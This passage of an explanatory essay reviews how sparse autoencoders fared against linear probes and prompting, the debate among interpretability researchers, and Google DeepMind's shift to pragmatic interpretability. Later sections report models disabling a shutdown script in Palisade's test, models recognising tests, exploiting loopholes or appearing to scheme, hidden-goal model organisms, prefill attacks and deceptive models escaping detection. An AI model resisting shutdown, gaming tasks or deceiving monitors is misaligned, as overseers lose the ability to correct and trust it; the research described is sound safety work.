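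Kantamneni and Engels still regard this kind of work as the best case for SAEs. The work was much quicker with an SAE because the website Neuronpedia already offers searchable, labeled latents. They also expect the simpler method, a linear probe, to miss some faults because it gives only one direction to inspect, rather than the ranked list an SAE gives. For example, it could miss an accidental pattern that is only the second or third strongest signal in the data.

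Karvonen and colleagues (2024) also reported a positive result when they tried to stop a model from using regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, in its code. With little labelled data available, switching off SAE latents worked better than the baselines. Neither Kantamneni and colleagues nor Smith and colleagues report a simpler method that has since matched it. Smith and colleagues still discount the result because they consider the setting rather contrived and "is a regular expression" the kind of simple concept that SAEs probably capture easily.

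In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues worked on a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and had learned to rely on gender. They used human judgement to identify the SAE latents related to gender and removed them, without using any data labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks has accepted that the task was easier than he had thought, and he is now less confident that the method will work on harder ones. He maintains that very few other methods can even attempt the underlying problem, which is to remove a known shortcut without labelled examples of it.

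Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reported that SAE probes did better than baselines on datasets relevant to safety, but their SAE probes combined information from many tokens, while the baselines used only one. The same imbalance had favoured SAEs in the early results of Kantamneni and colleagues. Researchers have also used SAEs in an exercise where teams search a model for a hidden objective, which belongs with the later safety work.

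Almost all of these comparisons used open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, largely because public SAEs exist for them. The table lists the main results.

| Task | Source | Winner | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting harmful intent, out of distribution | Smith and colleagues | Linear probe | AUROC about 0.999; the best SAE probes came close |
| Probing, last token only | Kantamneni and colleagues | Baselines | SAEs won 2.2% of comparisons |
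| Probing, all tokens | Kantamneni and colleagues | Baselines | SAEs won 8.7% of comparisons |
| Detecting listed concepts | Wu and colleagues | Difference between averages | 0.942 to 0.695, or to 0.917 with a better choice of latent |
| Steering towards listed concepts | Wu and colleagues | Prompting | 0.894 to 0.165 |
| Steering with selected latents | Jørgensen and Hansen | Prompting | SAEs about level with LoRA on several sites |
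| Unlearning several biology topics | Farrell and colleagues | Fine-tuning | SAE side effects similar or larger |
| Detecting deception | Apollo Research | Linear probe | No figure in Smith and colleagues' account |
| Detecting misuse of biology | Bricken, Marcus and colleagues | SAE | Slight; a stronger baseline erased most of the gain on other data |
| Finding faults in datasets | Kantamneni and colleagues | Draw | Same faults found; SAEs quicker to use |
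| Preventing regular expressions | Karvonen and colleagues | SAE | Better than baselines when labelled data were scarce |

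## Do the failed tests count against sparse autoencoders or against interpretability as a whole?

Researchers who accept all of these results still disagree about what they imply. SAEs may fail to find the concepts that models use. Or SAEs may find them, but even a perfect dictionary of those concepts would have failed the tests. A third possibility is that these tasks don't require looking inside a model, in which case the results count against interpretability in general.

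Much of this debate took place in the comments on the post by Smith and colleagues. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher and first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, copied in an exchange from X in which he, Tom McGrath and Neel Nanda argued about the post. Nanda leads the Google DeepMind team that published it.

### The argument from probing

The harmful-intent test supports a short argument:

1. If an SAE's latents matched the concepts a model uses, a probe restricted to a few latents would generalise better to unfamiliar data than a linear probe on the full activations.
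2. The restricted probes generalised worse.
3. So the latents do not match the concepts the model uses.

The argument is valid, and the evidence for the second statement is fairly good, since Kantamneni and colleagues saw the same pattern on most of their own shifted datasets. But the premise about generalisation is doubtful.

Smith and colleagues later explained that their prediction had assumed harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of a few basic concepts. Some, such as danger or violence, would be part of what makes a request harmful, while others, such as the wording people use to get round a model's safety training, would only tend to accompany harmful requests. They expected the SAE to represent each concept with one latent or a small group of latents, and a sparse probe to pick out the relevant ones. After seeing the results, they were "a lot more confused" about whether even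 an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

Marks thinks the failed experiment might not count against sparse autoencoders. In his view, it tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on only a few sensibly chosen concepts. This is a claim about classification, and it could be false even if a sparse autoencoder split a model's activations perfectly into concepts that people understand. He called the arguments for that claim somewhat weak, though he was glad that the team had run the experiment.

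A little algebra shows why he could be right. Suppose an SAE is perfect, so that every activation is exactly the sum of its concept directions $d_i$, each multiplied by a strength $f_i$. A linear probe with weights $w$ and offset $b$ then gives the score

$$w \cdot x + b = \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + b$$

The linear probe is therefore already a probe on the true concepts, with weight $w \cdot d_i$ on concept *i*. Restricting it to five concepts sets all the other weights to zero. The restriction helps if the excluded concepts are accidental patterns in the training data and hurts if they are relevant.

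Suppose the harmful prompts in the training data are all about weapons or fraud, but some in the test data are about stalking. The sparse probe uses the latents for weapons and fraud and gives no weight to the one for stalking. If the linear probe's weight vector is the sum of the weapons and fraud directions, and the stalking direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with each, the linear probe gives stalking a weight of 0.6, even though no training prompt was about it. The sparse probe therefore does worse on the stalking prompts, although the SAE has found every concept correctly.

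A LessWrong commenter also argued that the model may have its own concept, "schmarmful intent", that nearly matches what the benchmark's labels mean by harmful. A linear probe learns the benchmark's version from the labels, whereas a good SAE should find the model's version and would lose some accuracy as a result. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt.

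Marks would accept a different test as fair, one in which people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones go into a probe. Kantamneni and colleagues came close to this by having a language model rank latents by relevance, and the gains were small.

### Nanda's reply

Nanda answered that the probing results were only one of his reasons for losing confidence in SAEs. Attempts at several other practical tasks, including unlearning, had also failed. SAEs had many known defects, such as absorption and missing features. The few successes seemed niche or contrived, or were confined to discovery. He thought good uses would have been easier to find if SAEs were as powerful as people had hoped. He admitted it was awkward to announce this broader change of mind alongside a study that explained only part of it. His team disagreed about how much weight the out-of-distribution result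 deserved.

He also thought the size of the gap mattered. He would have been satisfied with SAE probes slightly worse than linear ones, but he took a large gap to mean that the SAE had missed the right concepts, "whether because harmful intent isn't a true concept, or because our SAEs suck". If the first explanation is right and the model has no single concept of harmful intent, even a perfect SAE would have no latent for it, and probes on it might also do worse than linear ones. We therefore can't tell from the gap whether SAEs find the model's concepts.

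Nanda's practical conclusion doesn't depend on why the SAE failed. He argued that if the case for SAEs rests on their usefulness, they should be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. A developer who wants to catch harmful requests should still use the linear probe. Marks's objection is strong against the claim that SAEs have missed the model's concepts, but it does little to justify using SAEs as detectors.

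### How far one result should change a belief

Bayes' rule shows how much depends on the premise about generalisation. Let *H* be the hypothesis that SAEs find the model's concepts, and *E* the observation that SAE probes lose to linear probes on unfamiliar data. The probability of *H* after observing *E* is

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \neg H)\,P(\neg H)}$$

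These numbers are invented. Suppose that we initially give *H* a 50 per cent chance of being true, and that SAE probes would lose 90 per cent of the time if *H* were false.

| View of the premise | Chance of losing if SAEs do find the concepts | Belief in *H* after the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Good latents nearly always make better probes | 10% | 10% |
| Either view could be right, with equal probability | 40% | 31% |
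| Even perfect latents usually lose, as Marks suspects | 70% | 44% |

The same experiment almost refutes *H* for a reader who accepts the premise and barely matters to one who shares Marks's doubts.

Nanda in effect replies by combining several results. Four pieces of weak evidence can together justify a sizeable change of mind. Suppose four independent failures are each 70 per cent likely if *H* is true and 90 per cent likely if it is false. The odds on *H* then fall from 1 to (0.7/0.9)⁴, or about 0.37, which lowers its probability from 50 to 27 per cent.

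But the real tests were not independent. Most of them started with a concept the researchers already had in mind and measured how well an SAE could detect or change it. If SAEs are bad at such tasks for reasons unrelated to *H*, one cause could explain all four failures, and the belief should stay closer to 44 per cent. The defects Nanda listed are better evidence on this point, because researchers found several of them by examining SAEs directly.

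### Who gets the credit when a baseline wins

Marks agreed that defects such as poor reconstruction should lower people's opinion of SAEs specifically. But he drew a different lesson from many of the comparisons that SAEs lost. When a simpler method matches an SAE, the SAE's success becomes less impressive, and fewer tasks may need interpretability than people had thought. Which of these two conclusions matters more depends on which method won.

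If a sparse autoencoder loses to another method that helps people understand a model's internals, the result favours one interpretability method over another and doesn't count against interpretability as a whole. But if the better method is a black-box one, which uses only the model's inputs and outputs, interpretability is less necessary for the task. Marks put the success of text search in an exercise about hidden objectives almost entirely in the second category, because it showed that researchers can learn more from training data without interpretability than he had realised.

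The table applies his distinction to the results described so far.

| Result | Successful alternative | What loses support |
|---|---|---|
| Missing features and poor reconstruction | None needed | SAEs |
| Finding faults in datasets | Linear probe, with researchers reading the texts it responds to | SAEs, in favour of another interpretability method |
| Steering towards listed concepts | Prompting | Interpretability as a whole |
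| Removing a gender shortcut | Deleting gendered words | Interpretability as a whole |
| Detecting harmful intent | Linear probe used as a classifier | Disputed |

SAEs' loss to prompting in AxBench therefore looks worse for the field than their loss to a linear probe in finding dataset faults. One participant in the exchange, who had worked on the project's early experiments, had already become less optimistic about interpretability more broadly and moved towards other work on model internals and evaluations.

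Black-box methods that outperform interpretability today may not keep doing so. Someone replying to Marks in the same thread accepted that prompting and similar methods can answer many questions about why a model behaves as it does, but warned that this might not hold for future models. That possibility is a reason to keep studying internals, but it is a prediction and doesn't yet count as a success for interpretability.

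### Does a linear probe count as interpretability?

The last row of the table is disputed because a linear probe can use a model's activations without explaining them. Marks holds that a probe used only as a classifier is not an interpretability method in the relevant sense. The developer then looks only at the score. The probe becomes an interpretability tool when researchers study the direction it has found, as Kantamneni and colleagues did when they looked for the texts that activated it most strongly.

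On this view, the near-perfect detection of harmful intent is a success for ordinary machine learning and makes interpretability less necessary. On a broader definition that includes any method that works with a model's internals, the same result is one of the field's best. Developers can use the method to monitor a model with little compute, and Smith and colleagues expect such monitoring to have many practical uses.

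Some evidence favours Marks's narrower definition. A probe can detect a concept well without finding a direction that the model uses to produce it. In AxBench, the linear probe did very well at detection and very badly at steering. Another commenter, who had compared such methods in 2023, also reported that linear probes classified well, often by fitting accidental correlations, but that their directions were no use for changing the model's behaviour. A high detection score is therefore weak evidence that anyone understands how the model represents the concept.

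However, a linear probe needs access to activations, which a black-box method does not. A successful probe therefore gives a company a good reason to build tools that read activations, but it gives a funder a much weaker reason to pay for research into what the activations mean. The two could agree on the facts of the harmful-intent test and still credit different fields, so an account of interpretability's successes should make clear whether it includes probes.

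### Three views of where the value lies

How damaging the failed tests are also depends on what someone wanted from SAEs. People who wanted a complete and exact decomposition have the most to reconsider. Enumerative safety, for example, needs a dictionary that is both complete and accurate. Marks said he had not fully realised how many people valued SAEs as a step towards enumerative safety, and agreed that they should be disappointed.

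His own hopes were lower. He had long doubted that exact interpretability would be much more useful than a vague, approximate kind, and argued that if interpretability will ever be useful, the approximate kind should be useful already. Smith and colleagues also thought a decent approximation might be enough to debug a strange failure or detect a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims.

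A second group values discovery. McGrath called unsupervised learning (learning without labels) "the only way to actually learn something new". Nanda agreed that discovery remained promising, but considered it a weaker claim than the original hope, which had also included a precise and complete account of a model's concepts. *Position*, a paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues for the machine-learning conference ICML, defends SAEs on the grounds that they may be poor tools for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that this distinction separates the negative results from the positive ones.

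The distinction fits most of the evidence, but SAEs still have to be compared with other methods. Linear probes found the same faults in datasets that SAEs had found. The reply to Marks quoted above compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups without labels. Both can give a useful first impression, but they miss things and divide the data in odd ways. Once researchers have a hypothesis, a method trained on labels will probably serve them better. It was also unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than black-box methods, which don't require training a large dictionary first.

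Marks's rough personal estimate is that discovery accounts for only about 35 per cent of interpretability's expected value, and he suspected that Nanda would say nearly all. Marks thinks most of the value comes from overseeing a model's thinking when no available data isolate the part that matters, which explains why he thought researchers were choosing the wrong tests.

The difficult case is when good and bad reasoning produce the same answers. One model might always give the answer it believes is correct, while another always gives the answer its human judge believes is correct. They agree whenever the judge is right, but the judge's labels reward the second model when the judge is wrong. Researchers can't train a reliable honesty probe on those labels, but the two models might differ internally in a way a person could recognise. Unlike in discovery, researchers know what problem they are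 looking for and lack only the labelled examples.

### Testing oversight without labels

Marks and colleagues had tried a small version of this in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, where they applied a method called SHIFT to the biography classifier, using biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. Suppose that every nurse in the training examples is a woman and every professor is a man. A classifier can then predict the profession from gender alone, and no one could tell from the training data that it is doing so. The obvious remedy is to add biographies of male nurses and female professors, but SHIFT is for cases where none are available.

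The researchers look for the SAE latents that influence the classifier's answer. A person reads the texts that activate each latent and judges whether it concerns the profession or only gender. The researchers then switch off the gender latents and use the rest of the model as an improved classifier. Marks is impressed that the method removes a known shortcut without gender labels, but he doubts that interpretability was needed to discover the shortcut.

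After another researcher showed that deleting gendered words worked about as well as SHIFT, Marks distinguished whether SHIFT worked as intended from whether it did better than a simple alternative, which the original experiment had not done. SHIFT did work as intended, although it might have failed if switching off the latents had left enough information for the classifier to recover gender. But it did not do better than the simple alternative on this dataset.

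Marks was wary of defending SHIFT on the grounds that it would work on harder problems where deleting words fails. SHIFT might have worked only because its latents responded to the same gendered words, in which case it would fail wherever word deletion does. He was uncertain about this, but the only other technique he knew for the problem was the concept bottleneck network, which must base its predictions on a list of concepts that people have named. A better test would use a shortcut that no list of words can capture, such as a writing style.

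Another commenter asked whether the problem would arise in practice, since the effort spent on interpretability could go into creating the missing data. This objection is strong for professions and gender, because somebody can find biographies of male nurses. It is weaker when a model can answer questions that its judges cannot. Researchers can build cases in which they know the answer and the judge does not, but a probe trained on those cases may fail on questions that no person can answer. Marks's argument is most convincing for such questions, but they also make it hardest to check whether a method works.

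### Was the programme misconceived from the start?

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argued that SAEs were the latest failure of a mistaken approach. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had criticised interpretability for years. The essay appeared in AI Frontiers a month after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for more interpretability research and predicted something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years.

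In their essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott mainly argue that neural networks are complex systems, whose behaviour arises from vast numbers of weak interactions. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking each molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that a model's weights can fill terabytes, so any explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out nearly everything, including the unusual cases in which much of the danger lies. If a paragraph could capture a model's behaviour, a far smaller model should have been possible.

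They also point to the record of earlier methods. These had produced striking pictures of what single neurons in image classifiers respond to, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Some maps meant to show which parts of an image influenced a decision barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the network. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding components involved in one task in a 70-billion-parameter model, but their explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns from more than a decade of such work "roughly nonexistent".

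The point about compression is a strong objection to the goal of complete understanding, and especially to enumerative safety, which has to catch rare cases. It is a weaker objection to partial explanations, because an engineer who wants to know why a model refused one request does not need a summary of the whole model. Software could also search a full description with millions of entries, if the entries were accurate.

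The comparison with molecules is less apt because an SAE latent is a pattern across many neurons, so SAEs already describe the network at a level above its smallest parts. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which also studies patterns across many neurons, but in which researchers start with a human concept such as honesty and look for the activity that corresponds to it. They don't have to explain a whole dictionary of latents this way, but they are much less likely to find a concept that nobody had thought of.

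Representation engineering has to beat simple baselines too. One method from the original representation engineering paper, taking the difference between average activations, was excellent at detection in AxBench but far behind prompting at steering. If losing to prompting counts against the mechanistic approach, it also counts against representation engineering, at least for steering.

The record is a good reason to distrust the next promising method until someone has compared it with a strong baseline, but it doesn't settle whether to keep looking for such methods. Kantamneni and Engels noted that many great scientific advances took years to prove useful. They thought it reasonable to pursue a more ambitious form of SAE, as long as people did not confuse doing so with believing in current SAEs. Hendrycks and Hiscott would let some of this work continue, but with fewer resources and with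 safety plans that assume it will fail.

The two published versions of their essay differ on the point in dispute. The newsletter version reports that Google DeepMind was giving lower priority to mechanistic interpretability, while the version on the magazine's website refers only to SAEs. The website version is closer to what the team had written in March. Smith and colleagues still considered interpreting the concepts in a model's activations a crucial problem, and planned to work next on comparing models with each other and on studying models built to deceive.

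## How did Google DeepMind's team restate the purpose of its work?

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that research on one of its tools, SAEs, was no longer a priority. By December the team had also changed its view of what interpretability was for. It had given up complete reverse engineering as its goal and was encouraging other researchers to change course too.

### What the team gave up and what it kept

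Smith and colleagues wrote in March that they did not consider SAEs useless and had not committed to abandoning them, but suspected that the field had somewhat over-invested in them. They thought this investment had made most sense when SAEs seemed likely to transform the rest of interpretability, which now looked unlikely. They still wanted people to find out why SAEs fail at practical tasks, and said they might return to SAEs if someone made significant progress on the main defects. They were also interested in worse SAEs if these took much less compute to train. That trade would make sense for someone who just wants a useful tool, but not for someone looking for a network's true units of computation.

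Neel Nanda went further later that year in an interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Wiblin reported that Nanda thought the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead. A forum post about the episode, *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, quotes Nanda as saying that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". His doubts went well beyond SAEs, as he saw no realistic way for researchers to understand enough of a model's complexities to give the robust guarantees that some people want. Supporters of enumerative safety had hoped for that kind of guarantee.

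Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* set out the full position in December. The team's main priority is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, to turn out well for humanity. It had hoped that reverse engineering would eventually help, but in practice it had concentrated on gaining a deep general understanding of networks. Now it would work on safety problems directly and measure its progress on concrete tasks. The team begins its answer to one likely objection, "Aren't You Just Giving Up?", with "Maybe?" and concedes that, in a strictly technical sense, it was giving up on complete reverse engineering.

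The team called reverse engineering one bet among several and could not rule out that it would succeed with more time and investment. It was unsure whether too many people were doing this work. But it recommended that the next researcher deciding what to work on choose a safety-relevant task on a modern model, which it thought would probably do more good.

The team wants to judge ambitious reverse engineering by what it makes possible on practical tasks, not by reconstruction error. This standard would be hard to accept for researchers who still aim to explain a whole network, because a shrinking error is the most natural sign of progress toward that goal. They would have to treat that progress as unproven until it helped with a practical task.

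### How much did the SAE results cause the change?

Smith and colleagues called their probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They gave more weight to the overall record, including failures that other groups had reported. This evidence was their case for working less on SAEs, but it doesn't by itself explain why the team stopped pursuing reverse engineering by any method.

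In December, Google DeepMind added that AI models had become much more interesting to study. Recent models sometimes recognise tests, exploit loopholes in their tasks or appear to scheme, so researchers can now investigate behaviour that used to be hypothetical. Researchers have also become better at building model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a particular fault. Because they know the fault, they can check whether a method finds it. The team had complained that SAE research lacked any such ground truth.

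The team also listed obstacles to reverse engineering, only some of which come from SAEs. With SAEs, larger dictionaries keep finding new concepts in what smaller ones left as error, which suggests that the error contains real information and not just interference between directions. Self-repair would remain an obstacle even with a perfect dictionary. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, so an important component can look unimportant.

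Long written reasoning creates a further problem because most interpretability tools study a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token. In a companion piece on research areas, Google DeepMind estimates that a model with about 50 layers can perform about 100 steps in sequence during one pass. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, with each token feeding into the next pass, it can perform about 100,000 steps. The model also picks each token partly at random, which makes it hard to trace an answer back through the text. A researcher who edits one sentence of the reasoning will often get a completely different continuation, and it is then unclear what to compare. These problems would have remained even if SAEs had beaten linear probes at detecting harmful intent.

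The order of events also suggests that the SAE results were only part of the cause. In a talk that December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he had learned little from the first half of 2024, when his team was trying to improve its reconstruction scores. His view changed when the team began to ask what it could do with SAEs. The team therefore got the negative results because it had already started to judge its work by practical tasks. The failure of SAEs then became its main example of why such tasks matter. The ideas were not new either. In December the team thanked Rohin Shah, a colleague and co-author of the March post, for having been right about many of them long before the rest of the team.

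The SAE results, together with similar results from other groups, seem to have caused the March decision and made the December one easier to defend. Better SAEs might have kept the team working on them for longer, but they would not have removed the problem of long reasoning or made the new safety problems less attractive. Google DeepMind now considers the new approach's apparent usefulness the strongest argument for it. The team denies that it changed direction to prove its value to Google. Outsiders can't easily check this, although several researchers outside AI companies had argued for much the same approach.

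### From a safety goal to a proxy task

Under the new method, researchers start with a theory of change, an account of how their work could make advanced AI safer. They then derive a more specific goal that would bring them closer to that outcome, which the team calls a North Star. They usually can't test this goal directly because it concerns models that don't exist yet, so they choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models.

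For a group that wants to catch an AI secretly working against its developers, a suitable North Star would be to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems. As a proxy task, some researchers could train a model to have a hidden goal and ask others, who don't know the goal, to find it. The team considers a proxy task good if succeeding at it would make you believe you had made progress towards the North Star. By this criterion, reducing the reconstruction error of an SAE is a bad proxy task, because nobody knows how low the error must be before anything useful follows.

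Nanda described his team's way of choosing projects as a series of filters. The team starts with everything that might help AGI go well, then keeps the problems that seem essential, then those that interpretability researchers are especially well suited to work on, and finally those it can study on current models. He thinks far more problems now pass the last filter than a year earlier.

Once they have a task, the researchers try the simplest methods first, a rule the team calls method minimalism. They might change the prompt, steer the model, train a linear probe or read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. They might also use a prefill attack, in which they write the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. Google DeepMind wants people to develop a new method only after the standard ones have failed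 on the task, and then to compare it with them. The rule allows complicated methods that demonstrably work, but it would have excluded much of what the team did in 2024.

Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang followed this plan in a project on training data that contain a misleading cue. Their theory of change was to gain more control over fine-tuning, and their North Star was to have that control even when nobody can remove the cue from the data. For the proxy task, they put the cue in every training example and tried to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. Several ideas failed, but removing the directions for the unwanted concept from the model's activations during training worked. Marks had wanted interpretability to solve a similar problem with SHIFT, which suggests that a practical task can still be hard.

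### A time limit for curiosity

Researchers can also start a project from curiosity rather than a task, provided that they choose a starting point likely to matter for future systems and set a time limit. The team usually aims for two weeks. When the time is up, the researchers look for a task that could confirm what they think they have found. If they can't find one, they should generally move on, and the team advises against extending the deadline more than once.

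Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin used this approach to study what a language model learns when developers train it to reason. They compared the reasoning model with the base model it came from, measuring how much the two models' predictions differed at each token. The predictions differed mainly in a few places, especially at the start of sentences where the reasoning model went back to check its work, often with the word "Wait". When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model could continue reasonably well. They suspected that the base model could already backtrack but had not learned when to.

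They found this explanation first and then chose a task to test it. The base model wrote the text, and the reasoning model only decided when the base model should backtrack. A steering vector then pushed the base model to do so. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which is better evidence for their explanation than the pattern of differences alone.

The team admits that some good research doesn't fit its schedule. Jack Lindsey, who leads a small group at Anthropic, finds tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful along the way. One project he supervised began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers tried things for a month or two before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to correspond to it. Until then, they had no practical question to test, such as whether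 holding that direction at a high value makes the model harder to manipulate. Google DeepMind concedes that the project might have failed if it had started with proxy tasks. A strict two-week limit might also have ended it. The team attributes Lindsey's success to good judgement and early access to new models, and doesn't expect most of its readers to have the same advantages.

### The Gemini shutdown investigation

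The team's main example of method minimalism is an investigation of why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, had designed the test. A model works through a series of maths problems on a computer, using a command to request each new problem. Before finishing the series, it learns that the computer will shut down if it requests another problem. It can find and disable the script that carries out the shutdown, and some models did so even after being asked to allow the shutdown.

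Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* examines why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted being shut down during a maths task. The behaviour looks like self-preservation, which would be worrying in a more powerful system, but the model may instead have had conflicting instructions and put the maths first. White-box methods took a lot of resources to use on such a large model, so the team started by reading its chain of thought, which described an attempt to finish what the model took to be its main task. The team then changed the prompt to say clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, and Gemini complied every time. The team stopped there because these simple methods had answered its question.

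Reading the model's reasoning was not enough, since a model's account of its own behaviour can be wrong. Under the changed prompt, Gemini should have kept resisting if it valued its survival above its instructions, and complied if it had misjudged which instruction came first. Its compliance rules out a strong drive for self-preservation in this setting, but not a weak one, since a model with a weak drive might also obey a sufficiently firm order.

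Other models were less consistent. In *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, Palisade compared several wordings of the instruction, the strongest of which placed it above "literally any other instruction". Clearer wording reduced resistance in OpenAI's reasoning models but did not eliminate it. The Google DeepMind team also mentions later Palisade work in which some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted despite the clarification. The team speculates that these models treat the shutdown script as another coding puzzle, but could not investigate because the models are closed.

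*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The clarity of the instruction affected whether models obeyed it, as the team's explanation would predict. But models were consistently less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing rules. If the models had only been unsure which instruction mattered more, one would expect them to obey it more often there. Confusion may explain Gemini's behavior in the team's version of the test, but it doesn't explain shutdown resistance in general.

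A commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* argued that the team had missed what makes these cases interesting. People worry about shutdown resistance partly because almost any goal is easier to achieve while still running. An AI could resist being switched off just to finish some maths problems, without valuing its own survival. On this view, Gemini's reasoning is a small example of the problem rather than a reassuring alternative to it. The team's finding can still be true, but a correct explanation of one incident can leave the larger safety question open, even when the explanation passes its test.

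### From "and" to "or"

The shutdown investigation used no activations, so it would not count as mechanistic interpretability under the usual definition. Google DeepMind defines "mechanistic" work as being about a model's weights and activations, and "interpretability" work as being about understanding or explaining the model's behaviour. The team used to take on only projects that met both definitions, but it now accepts any project that meets at least one, which covers three of the four cells in this table. The team named the cells, and the examples come from its own and others' work.

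| | To understand or explain behaviour | For other purposes |
|---|---|---|
| **White-box methods** | Mechanistic interpretability, such as finding latents that show whether a model knows facts about a person | Model internals, such as probes that monitor for misuse |
| **Black-box methods** | Black-box interpretability, such as the shutdown investigation | Standard machine learning |

Black-box interpretability can be more systematic than reading a transcript. To find out how much one sentence in a chain of thought matters, researchers can delete everything from that sentence onwards and let the model finish the problem 100 times. They then do the same while keeping the sentence. If $p_{before}$ and $p_{after}$ are the shares of correct answers in the two sets, the importance of the sentence is

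$$p_{after} - p_{before}$$

If 40 of 100 answers were correct without the sentence and 85 of 100 were correct with it (invented figures), the sentence would raise the chance of success by 45 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is about 6 points, so 100 samples for each condition are enough to detect a crucial step but too few to detect one that adds only 3 or 4 points.

The team no longer believes that white-box methods are inherently more rigorous than black-box ones. In its view, either kind can mislead, and rigour comes from testing hypotheses and combining several sources of evidence. That is a reasonable lesson from the SAE results, in which many latents had convincing labels but failed in use. However, Google DeepMind expects that developers will eventually build models that reason in vectors instead of words, and that this will break chain-of-thought monitoring.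 Researchers would then need white-box methods for questions that they can answer today by reading the chain of thought.

The team says that its new approach is not really mechanistic interpretability and that the name doesn't matter. It puts probes used only to classify under model internals, so it agrees with Marks that they are not interpretability, but it sees no reason to avoid working on them.

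The broader definition therefore does very little to defend the earlier claims. The team's two most prominent examples are the shutdown investigation and Anthropic's use of a steering vector to make a model stop recognising that it was being tested. Neither belongs in the cell for mechanistic interpretability. They are evidence that the team and others like it can do useful safety work, but not that explaining a network's mechanisms is useful. The successes that belong in that cell are mostly discoveries, such as the latents for known and unknown people and places. Steering with these latents could make a model invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance, or claim ignorance when asked an easy question.

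The team does defend the value of interpretability researchers, arguing that they are used to working with model internals, investigating strange behaviour in depth and testing competing explanations. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Nobody has compared interpretability researchers with other machine-learning researchers on the same safety problem, and the shutdown case is a weak example of special expertise, since Palisade had also tested clearer prompts. The team itself finds it hard to judge how rare this scientific mindset is.

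### Incriminating a model instead of clearing it

The companion piece lists the team's goals for the broader approach, including low-compute monitors for dangerous behaviour, ways to check what a safety technique has actually changed in a model, and methods of influencing what a model learns during training. The team still includes SAEs as one way to generate hypotheses about a model's behaviour.

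The aim the team calls the science of misalignment departs most clearly from the older case. Suppose a model inserts a security flaw into important monitoring software. The model's developers need to know whether it was scheming or had made a mistake, because scheming would call for drastic action and a mistake for a repair. If they raise the alarm, they will also need evidence that convinces other people. Google DeepMind summarises this goal as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". The researchers investigate one action and collect evidence for and against particular explanations of it, without having to prove that the model would never do anything dangerous.

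The team thinks interpretability can currently give good qualitative insights, but not complete or precise ones. This suits it to explaining individual incidents, which an investigator can do with a partial understanding of the model, whereas enumerative safety needed a complete one.

But the new goal is more achievable partly because it gives up the original hope of telling a harmless model from one that behaves well only while someone is watching, which is the hardest case. Researchers can't investigate a suspicious action until the model has taken one. The team acknowledges in a footnote that its approach doesn't tell us what to do about a model that seems aligned but might be deceiving us.

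### Do proxy tasks reward understanding?

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that judging interpretability by tasks will eventually drive out understanding. Interpretability methods need resources that black-box methods don't, and under the new approach the two have to compete. The work that survives will be whatever scored well, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. One example is methods that translate activations into sentences. Such a translation may help with a task, but nobody can trace which part of the activation produced it, and the translating model may make up thoughts that the original model never had. The essay concludes that researchers should either "commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric".

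Google DeepMind's team had anticipated part of this. It warns about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one when people optimise for it. Its example is a lie detector that responds only when a model openly writes that it should lie. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model writes this for 95 of the 100 lies in a benchmark. The detector catches 95 per cent of them, but it would catch only 5 per cent of the lies from a later model that does so for 5 lies in 100. The team therefore recommends looking regularly for ways that success on the task could fail to reflect progress towards the real goal, or North Star, testing on different data, and replacing the task when it stops tracking that goal.

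The team also replies that a proxy task can measure understanding itself. A hypothesis about a model should lead to a prediction that could turn out wrong. For example, members of the team claimed in an earlier paper that a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests. If so, removing that direction should make the model comply, and it did. In the exercise described above, where researchers search for a goal that others have hidden in a model, the task itself is to understand the model. The team adds that beating other methods matters less when a project contributes an explanation rather than a method. For example, the test of "Wait" sentences was informative whether or not there was a better way of finding them.

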